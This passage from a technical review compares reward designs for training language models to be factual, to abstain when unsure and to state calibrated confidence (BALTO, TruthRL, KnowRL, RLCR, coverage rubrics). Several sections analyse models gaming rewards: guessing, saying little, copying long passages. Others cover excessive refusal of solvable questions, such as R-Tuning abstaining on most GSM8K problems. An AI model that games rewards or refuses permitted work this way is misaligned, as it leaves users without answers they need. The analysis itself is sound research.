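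| 4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 / 100 / 80.3 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |
| 4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 / 100 / 62.2 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 |
| 4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 / 100 / 57.1 | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six settings and, among the four training methods, the highest product. Its lead in the product was often small, such as 1.6 points over FSPO and 2.1 over graded GRPO in two of the 8B settings. FSPO kept more claims with the 8B model but left many more errors in RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval answers, perhaps because it barely penalizes a false claim in an answer close to its group's average.

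The untrained 4B model still has a higher product than BALTO on two datasets: 62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth and 57.1 against 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. This does not necessarily mean that training made the answers worse. If the untrained model makes ten claims, three of them false, and the trained model makes only the seven true ones, the trained model's answer counts as less informative even though it keeps every true claim. The measure cannot distinguish this case from one where the trained model also drops true claims. Multiplying two averages also does not give the share of answers that are both faithful and informative.

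Other tests give some support to BALTO. One test on MT-RAG, a conversational dataset, measured the share of words from the reference answers that appeared in the model's answers. BALTO raised this share from 44.7% to 47.4%, while it was 44.4% with graded GRPO. This suggests that BALTO did not lose much useful content on that dataset. A different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared the baselines' answers with BALTO's on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. It chose the baseline less than half the time in 11 of 12 comparisons, but ties counted against the baseline, which exaggerates BALTO's lead. The judge did not compare BALTO with the untrained models.

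The faithfulness scores may also be too high, because the same verifier supplied the rewards and did the final evaluation. It classified 98.4% of the trained 8B model's RAGTruth answers as faithful, compared with 96.3% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.8.

### The conflict with Binary RAR

Graded GRPO had a higher product than all-or-nothing GRPO in five of the six settings. On RAGTruth with the 4B model, the products were 47.4 for graded GRPO and 19.1 for all-or-nothing GRPO. In contrast, Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported that Binary RAR's all-or-nothing reward preserved the usefulness of answers better than a graded reward.

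Binary RAR trained models to answer from memory and accepted any claim that the evidence did not contradict, whereas Li and colleagues supply a document and count every unsupported claim as a hallucination. An answer therefore loses its whole reward for a single harmless addition, which gives the policy more incentive to say little.

The KL penalty is probably just as important, since Binary RAR needed a strong enough one to keep answers from becoming short and uninformative. The objectives that Li and colleagues give for GRPO and BALTO, as written, contain no KL penalty. *Only Say What You Know* used a KL penalty with both kinds of reward, and its graded reward also favored detail and relevance. The two kinds of reward gave nearly equal results there.

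The informativeness measure also penalizes methods that remove false claims. Most of Binary RAR's shorter biographies would count as uninformative by this measure, although they kept almost all their true claims. But this penalty cannot fully explain graded GRPO's advantage, because graded GRPO was also more faithful in four of the six settings, and the faithfulness measure does not depend on the number of claims.

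When DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers, all-or-nothing GRPO won a larger share of its comparisons with BALTO than graded GRPO did in three of four settings, for example 45.1% against 37.2% on RAGTruth with the 8B model. Such a judge may therefore prefer the shorter answers that the product penalizes. Together, these differences leave the conflict unresolved. Running both rewards on the same task with several KL settings, and counting true claims separately, would do much to resolve it.

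### How accurate the labels must be

Wrong verdicts can do more harm when credit is finer, because averaging no longer dilutes them. If a verifier wrongly rejects one claim out of thirty, a graded reward falls by about 0.03, whereas a token-level method directly penalizes particular words that were true. Li and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes, and of other changes to BALTO, with Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval.

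| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| No reward for true tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Fixed reward of 0.3 for true tokens | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed reward of 1 for true tokens | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Half the balanced reward | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the balanced reward | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
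| 20% of false tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of true tokens labeled false | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

The balance between reward and penalty matters about as much as where the penalty is applied. The policy made fewer claims when true tokens earned no reward, and more claims but also more errors when they earned a fixed reward. It is harder to explain why a reward of 0.3 left more errors than a reward of 1.

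Penalizing whole claims reduced the product from 53.6 to 38.6, so the method depends on locating the error within a false claim. If a revenue figure is wrong, the words "total revenue" and the year are usually right, and the policy will have to produce them again in a correct answer. To locate the error, the verifier copies out the faulty text, which added only about 3% to the time it took to check an answer and an estimated 1% to each training step.

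Of the two kinds of random label error, labeling true tokens as false did much more harm. Mislabeling 20% of the true tokens lowered the product to 33.2, slightly below the untrained model's 34.6, whereas missing 20% of the false tokens lowered it only to 48.7. True tokens are far more common, so the same percentage produces many more mistakes. Suppose an answer has 95 true factual tokens and 5 false ones. Missing 20% of the false tokens leaves one unpenalized. Labeling 20% of the true tokens as false adds 19 undeserved penalties to the 5 deserved ones, so only 21% of the penalties fall on real errors. These extra labels also raise the reward for each remaining true token from 0.05 to 0.32.

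The requirement is therefore easier to state in terms of penalties than of overall accuracy. Let $h$ be the share of factual tokens that are false, $c$ the share of those that the verifier catches, and $f$ the share of true tokens that it wrongly labels false. The share of penalties that fall on real errors is

$$q=\frac{hc}{hc+(1-h)f}.$$

If 30% of the factual tokens are false and the verifier catches 90% of them, it can mislabel up to 9.6% of the true tokens and still have $q=0.8$. If only 3% are false, it can mislabel no more than 0.7%. A verifier that is accurate enough at the start of training may therefore be too inaccurate later, when the policy produces fewer false tokens.

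BALTO's own verifier gives an idea of how much accuracy is enough. In a sample of 90 answers that people checked, 81.3% of the claims it labeled false were false, and it caught 92.4% of the false claims. Within the claims it correctly labeled false, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were at fault. If claims contribute similar numbers of tokens, about 77% of the penalized tokens were at fault. BALTO worked well at that level and poorly when most penalties fell on true words, but the experiments do not show where between the two it starts to fail.

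Noisier labels can still help when combined with another reward. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were true and 19% of those with a count of 20 or more were false. CorVer, which combines small sentence scores with a reward for the correct final answer, still improved accuracy by 7.4 points. Without the final-answer reward, the gain fell to 2.2 points.

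## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

BALTO gives "I don't know" an advantage of zero, so it neither encourages nor discourages abstention. A method that scores whole answers must give abstention a reward, and the size of that reward relative to those for correct and incorrect answers determines how likely an answer should be to be correct before the policy gives it.

### When guessing pays

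Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is better than abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set $c=1$, so its policy should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average, which is more than the 1 point for refusing only if $p$ exceeds 2/3.

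| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer only if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| No errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (never better) |

Right-or-wrong scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even an answer with a 1% chance of being correct is worth giving. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimize models for these benchmarks are training them to guess. The same incentive exists when right-or-wrong scoring is the training reward, as it usually is in reinforcement learning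 for reasoning.

Models will always face questions they cannot answer reliably. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that pretraining leads to errors on one-off details even if the training text contains no mistakes. The earlier 2025 version of the paper gives the example of birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

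Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is the formula above solved for $c$. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9, and one of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2). If the question does not state the threshold, no single model can do best under every penalty, because a cautious model scores worse than a bold one when the penalty is small and better when it is large.

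### What keeps a model answering under a no-errors reward

A no-errors reward such as Binary RAR's always gives an abstention the full point, but it gives an answer the point only with probability $p$, the chance that the answer contains no errors. The KL penalty is therefore the only incentive for the policy to keep answering.

To see how much it helps, consider a single prompt. The policy maximizes

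$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The optimum given earlier, written with its normalizing constant $Z$, is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

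$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 70% of the time and abstains 10% of the time. The table gives the optimal percentage of each outcome for several strengths of the KL penalty.

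| $\beta$ | No-errors reward | TruthRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 / 46.2 / 17.9 | 60.3 / 28.6 / 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.7 / 24.0 / 25.3 | 88.4 / 5.7 / 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 66.7 / 0.0 / 33.3 | 100.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

The no-errors reward gives correct answers and abstentions the same reward, so their ratio stays at two to one. As the penalty weakens, wrong answers disappear, and the policy eventually answers correctly 2/3 of the time and abstains 1/3 of the time.

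### Why the optimum is out of reach on new questions

It would be surprising if a change in incentives alone took a model from being right 20% of the time to 67%, or to 100% with the TruthRL reward. The formula allows this because it lets the model raise the probability of each correct answer separately. The model can do that on training questions, where the rewards show which answers were right and it can memorize them. On a new question, it has no rewards to learn from and must rely on whatever it can tell about its own answers.

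Take the extreme case in which its right and wrong answers look exactly alike to it. The policy can then change only how often it answers. In the example, 2/9 of its attempts are right, so answering earns 2/9 on average under the no-errors reward. Applying the same formula to the choice between answering and abstaining gives

$$\frac{P(\text{abstain})}{P(\text{answer})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{(1-p)/\beta}.$$

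With $\beta=0.1$ and $p=2/9$, the policy abstains 99.6% of the time instead of 33.3%, which may be sensible for a question it would probably get wrong. But if 80% of its attempts are right, it still abstains 45% of the time with the no-errors reward, compared with about 0.03% with the TruthRL reward. A weaker penalty pushes the abstention rate under the no-errors reward toward 100%.

Actual training falls between these extremes because models can partly distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones, and developers stop training well before the optimum. Binary RAR's main run used $\beta=0.001$. At a value this low, the formula predicts abstention on nearly every uncertain question, but the policy still answered 44.8% of PopQA questions.

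### How reasoning training reduced refusals

Right-or-wrong rewards can make a model less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems, before training and 8% after. The other three models also refused less often after training.

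To counter this, the researchers had o3-mini rewrite solvable problems to make them unsolvable. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is given. The rewritten version omits "starting with 1", so many solutions fit. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 integers and gave a definite answer. The researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with rewritten ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point.

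| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, UMWP | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals, SelfAware (factual questions) | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy, AMC23 | 57% | 50% |

The refusal tests contain only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The trained model still attempts mathematics in the accuracy tests, but none of those tests contains ordinary factual questions. Its 99% on SelfAware could therefore mean that it recognizes unanswerable questions or that it has learned to refuse most factual questions.

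The reward can also teach a policy to refuse problems that are hard but solvable. Suppose 10% of training problems are unsolvable, the model cannot tell which, and it answers solvable ones correctly with probability $p$. Refusing earns 0.1 on average and answering earns $0.9p$, so refusing earns more whenever $p$ is below 11%. If half the problems are unsolvable, refusing earns more for any $p$ below 100%. This may explain why accuracy generally fell as Shi and colleagues added more unanswerable problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average accuracy on the solvable tests fell from about 36% with no unanswerable problems in training to 25% when they made up half. Some of the problems o3-mini rewrote to be unanswerable were probably also still solvable, since about 87% of its rewrites were correct in a manual check of 300 samples.

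### Giving abstention its own reward

TruthRL applies its three-way reward to questions that do have answers. A GRPO group containing only wrong answers and abstentions gives no training signal under a right-or-wrong reward, but the three-way reward gives the abstentions a positive advantage.

Wei and colleagues' formula penalizes abstention only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the group, although they describe the penalty as applying to any group that contains a correct answer. In a group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.375, and the abstention gets an advantage of about +0.44. The threshold is again 50%, with the group's success rate as the estimate of $p$.

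The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and also tested them on three other sets. On CRAG with retrieved documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version trained with a reward of −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions was correct 60.3% of the time, but it was wrong 39.5% of the time and almost never abstained.

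They also tried giving the model a full point for abstaining on questions that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. This slightly reduced the average score, perhaps because the list of unknown questions was fixed before training while the model's abilities kept changing.

### Telling useful abstention from excessive abstention

The number of correct answers a model loses by abstaining, for each wrong answer it avoids, is a better measure than its hallucination rate, which can fall even when the model abstains on the wrong questions. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, abstaining is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below $c$.

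The ratio should also be compared with that of a model that abstains at random, which would lose correct and wrong answers in the same proportions as it normally gives them. The table compares TruthRL with right-or-wrong training, using averages over the four question sets.

| Model | Right-or-wrong reward: correct / wrong | TruthRL: correct / wrong | Correct answers lost per wrong one avoided | Ratio for random abstention |
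|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Qwen, no documents | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% | 0.29 | 0.96 |

In every case, TruthRL lost far fewer correct answers than it would have by abstaining at random. These are net changes between separately trained models, so they also reflect some questions on which one model learned a better answer.

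Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the reward for saying "I don't know" rose from −0.5 to 0, the model lost only 0.15 correct answers for each wrong one it avoided. When the reward rose again to +0.5, the model lost 1.7 correct answers per error avoided. The second loss is expected with a 75% threshold, although the paper calls it excessive abstention. A policy that stops answering questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right should lose between one and three correct answers per error avoided.

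The neutral reward scored highest on the paper's main measure, which is correct answers minus wrong ones. That measure gives each outcome the same value as the neutral reward does. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, with 51.6 against 49.2. Developers therefore have to decide how bad errors are before they can choose the best abstention reward.

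R-Tuning, a supervised baseline, is a clearer example of excessive abstention. It fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to the questions the model always gets wrong. After this training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy there fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

### KnowRL checks the reasoning as well

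Ren and colleagues add two terms to their reward for correct answers and refusals. The policy gets +1 if it follows the required format and −1 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 point for the share of claims in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports. GPT-4o-mini checks the claims, and GRPO applies the total reward to the whole response.

The reward for reasoning can change the 2/3 threshold. If the reasoning earns $f_a$ on average when the model answers and $f_r$ when it refuses, answering pays when

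$$p>\frac{2-(f_a-f_r)}{3}.$$

Reasoning that contains no checkable claims earns 0. If a refusal contains no claims and an answer's reasoning is half supported, the threshold drops from 67% to 50%.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got about five questions right both before and after training. Because it had so few correct answers to lose, this test can hardly distinguish careful abstention from indiscriminate refusal. Training also stopped far from the optimum, because a policy that followed the 2/3 threshold would have refused nearly everything.

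Averaged over five responses per question, KnowRL training took the other model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, from 4.8% correct and 59.5% wrong on SimpleQA to 3.2% correct and 40.2% wrong. The model lost 0.08 correct answers for each wrong one avoided. That ratio is lower than any of TruthRL's, but random abstention would also have given 0.08. On a Chinese version of the test, the ratio was 0.13, compared with 0.12 for random abstention. KnowRL taught this model to refuse more often, but there is little sign that the model learned which questions to refuse. Its scores on the reasoning tests GPQA and AIME 2025 did not fall in the repeated runs.

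In an ablation, the researchers gave refusals a reward of −1, the same as wrong answers. Refusals rose early in training but then declined, and the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA ended at 78.7%. The researchers attribute the early rise to the penalty for wrong answers. However, refusals received the same penalty, so it gave the policy no incentive to refuse rather than answer wrongly.

Rewarding only the format and the supported claims in the reasoning did not help either, and 80.7% of answers were wrong. Most of KnowRL's reduction in errors on SimpleQA came from the reward for correct answers and refusals, which cut wrong answers to 60.7% without any checking of the reasoning.

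### Rewarding accurate confidence instead

An abstention reward sets one confidence threshold for answering, which applies to every user. If the model instead states its confidence in each answer, users can choose their own thresholds. For example, a doctor can ignore answers below 95%, and someone playing a quiz can accept answers at 30%. This works only if the stated confidence is informative about whether the answer is correct.

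Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward for this purpose, which they call RLCR. The policy gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

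$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The policy maximizes its expected reward by stating $q=p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be right. But the incentive to improve is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under right-or-wrong scoring.

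Some measures of forecasting accuracy would not work. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer that is 50% likely to be right would have an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The policy would earn more by giving an answer it knows to be wrong than by giving any answer less than about 65% likely to be right.

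Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error | Six other tests: AUROC |
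|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. For abstention, however, AUROC matters more than calibration error. A model that is right 62% of the time could give every answer a confidence of 62% and have no calibration error, but nobody could use that figure to decide which answers to reject. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is useful but far from reliable. Ranking HotpotQA answers by the average probability that the right-or-wrong model gave to their words worked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, though this method did worse on the other tests.

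### Confidence in each claim

A single confidence score is of little use for a biography with thirty claims, and abstaining from the whole biography discards its true claims along with the false ones. In the long-answer tests in *Only Say What You Know*, Qwen3-8B's F1@K score fell from 65.6 to 30.2 after training with a method that taught it to abstain, because every refusal counts as 0.

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to list its claims, each with a confidence, before writing an answer. A user can set a minimum confidence, and the model writes the final answer from the claims that meet that minimum. Liu and Wang first taught the model this format, then trained confidence and factuality in separate stages.

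The researchers used DPO to train the model's stated confidence. VeriScore checked the claims, and a larger model corrected the stated confidences and the reasoning behind them without changing the claims. The corrected version served as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. Because both versions make the same claims, the training signal comes mostly from the difference in confidence.

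For factuality, they used GRPO with the reward

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-0.6),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A response that is irrelevant, unverifiable or badly formatted gets −1 instead. A true claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Kang and colleagues' rewards of +2 and −3 imply the same threshold. The researchers found that replacing 0.6 with 1 made the model too conservative. This is what the arithmetic predicts, since a true claim then earns nothing and the policy can do no better than to leave out anything doubtful.

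GRPO applies this reward only to the words of the claims and masks the words that express confidence. Without the mask, rewarding a response for its many true claims would also reinforce whatever confidence it expressed.

| Training, tested on FactBench | Correct claims | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Format, then one GRPO reward for factuality and confidence | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.620 |
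| Format, then DPO for confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| Format, then DPO, then masked GRPO | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

Combining both goals in one reward improved factuality almost as much but did little for confidence. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Liu and Wang explain that true claims increasingly outnumbered false ones during training, so high confidence was usually a safe choice. Differences in which claims a response contained also affected the reward far more than the accuracy of its stated confidence did. RLCR avoids much of this problem because it judges one short answer at a time, and on HotpotQA more than a third of those answers were wrong.

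The final model's claims were correct more often than those of the model trained by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (84.4% against 77.1% on FactBench, and 65.9% against 47.1% on biographies). The comparison is imperfect, because the final model listed its own claims, while VeriScore extracted them from the answers of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model. On biographies, the final model was also slightly worse than the untrained model at ranking its claims, with an AUROC of 0.676 against 0.691.

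*Only Say What You Know* gets a similar result without a confidence reward. Its method labels each step of a model's reasoning "reliable" or "unreliable", depending on the share of the step's claims that VeriScore supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that rests on unreliable steps. The model learns to produce both the labels and the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts. Smaller models then learn from a larger model's predictions on the smaller models' outputs.

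This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 69.1 with fine-tuning alone and to 70.6 with both steps. Neither of the factuality rewards the paper tested had changed that score much. Fine-tuning alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 61.5 to 71.8, about four points higher than with either reward. GPT-5 both wrote the training answers and ran the final evaluation, which may have favored the method.

The labels affect what the model writes. Switching randomly chosen "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. Across three Qwen models, final answers were 56% to 63% shorter after training, while the reasoning shrank by at most 13%.

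## Keeping answers informative

A shorter answer is better only if the words it leaves out were false or unnecessary. An all-or-nothing factuality reward encourages the policy to drop useful true claims as well as false ones, because omitting a true claim doesn't lower the reward. In early runs with such a reward, Wang and colleagues saw one model's answers shrink sharply within a few training steps, and added a penalty for very short answers.

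The usual measures of informativeness give little information about what an answer leaves out. A policy can increase length with filler. It can also increase its claim count with facts the user didn't ask for, as happened when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded detail. A judge's overall preference accounts for relevance, but it is a single verdict on the whole answer and does not identify the missing facts.

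### Listing what an answer should contain

A coverage rubric lists the points that a good answer to a particular question should include and marks each as required or optional. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric for every question, using a reference document if there was one. GPT-OSS-120B then merged the two rubrics into one list of at most 25 points.

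Suppose a rubric has $r_t$ required points and $o_t$ optional ones, and an answer covers $r_c$ and $o_c$ of them. Its coverage score is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t,\\[2mm] 0.8 & \text{if } r_c=r_t \text{ and } o_t=0,\\[1mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t \text{ and } o_t>0.\end{cases}$$

For "Who is Leon Wildes?", the required points might be that he was an immigration lawyer, he represented John Lennon, the government was trying to deport Lennon, and Lennon was allowed to stay. The optional points might be the law firm Wildes founded and the book he wrote about the case. An answer with all four required points and the book scores $0.8+0.2\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.9$. Optional points count only once all the required ones are covered, so an answer with three required points and both optional ones scores only $0.8\times\tfrac{3}{4}=0.6$. Answer D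 has a long passage on immigration law and the most supported claims of the four answers, but it scores 0.2 because the only required point it covers is his profession.

The judge labels each point only as covered or missing, so an answer may get credit for addressing a point with a false statement. Training therefore still needs a separate factuality check.

### Five rewards compared

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 4,000 prompts. Half came with a document, and the other half were requests from real chatbot conversations. They trained each model with five rewards and kept everything else the same. In the table, $G$ is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's answer.

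Support, coverage and the number of factual sentences are averages over four sets of factual questions. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material in the prompt and grades answers with checklists. The creative-writing score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the model's writing to that of a fixed model.

| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
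|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| | $G$ | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| | $G+0.1\log(1+F)+0.1W$ | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| | $0.5G+0.5C$ | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| | $0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$ | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| | $C$ | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
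| | $G$ | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| | $G+0.1\log(1+F)+0.1W$ | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| | $0.5G+0.5C$ | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| | $0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$ | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| | $C$ | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

With Qwen, rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it lowered coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 and halved the creative-writing score. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, leaving fewer than one answer in ten fully supported. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar conflict earlier. When they removed their relevance reward, the policy made its answers complete by copying long passages.

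The reward that combines support, coverage and preference was the only one to improve support, CL-bench and creative writing in both models. With DeepSeek, though, combining only support and coverage did better on factual questions. It produced nearly as many fully supported answers as rewarding support alone, with much higher coverage. Adding preference improved creative writing but reduced support from 0.499 to 0.382.

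The paper's results for each test imply that its main table lists DeepSeek's figures for $G$ under the reward with detail and preference, and vice versa. Both rewards reduced coverage on all four tests, so the conclusion is the same either way.

In the same breakdown, about 70% of Qwen's loss of coverage under $G$ came from one test, biographies written from memory. The untrained model scored 0.39 on that test, while all five trained versions scored below 0.05. One of those versions was rewarded only for coverage, so the penalty for unsupported claims cannot explain the drop. On the other three tests, rewarding support alone lowered average coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, and the three-part reward raised it to 0.65. The overall figures therefore overstate the harm from rewarding support alone and understate the benefit of the three-part reward.

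The reward that includes detail and preference is not a fair test of the one it is modeled on. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that were supported, whereas this version gives no credit for support if even one sentence is unsupported. The rubric rewards also had an advantage on coverage, because the same procedure produced the training and test rubrics.

### Adding the scores or multiplying them

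Multiplying the support score $G$ by the coverage score $C$ gives a reward of 0 if any sentence lacks support, however complete the answer is. Adding the scores instead still rewards completeness when every answer in a GRPO group contains an unsupported sentence. Wang and colleagues report that multiplied rewards shared $G$'s weakness on CL-bench and creative writing, but their results tables include only the added versions.

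Adding the two scores can reward a refusal too generously. Under $0.5G+0.5C$, "I don't know" receives 0.5 because it contains no unsupported sentence, unless it is short enough to trigger the length penalty. An answer with a coverage score $C$ of 0.9 and one unsupported sentence receives only 0.45, because that sentence reduces $G$ to 0.

The added reward also makes guessing more attractive in answers that probably contain an error already. Suppose a rubric has ten required points, so that covering one more adds $0.5\times0.8/10=0.04$ until the list is complete. If a statement has probability $p$ of being true and counts only if it is, and the rest of the answer has probability $g$ of being fully supported, adding the statement pays when

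$$0.04p>0.5\,g\,(1-p).$$

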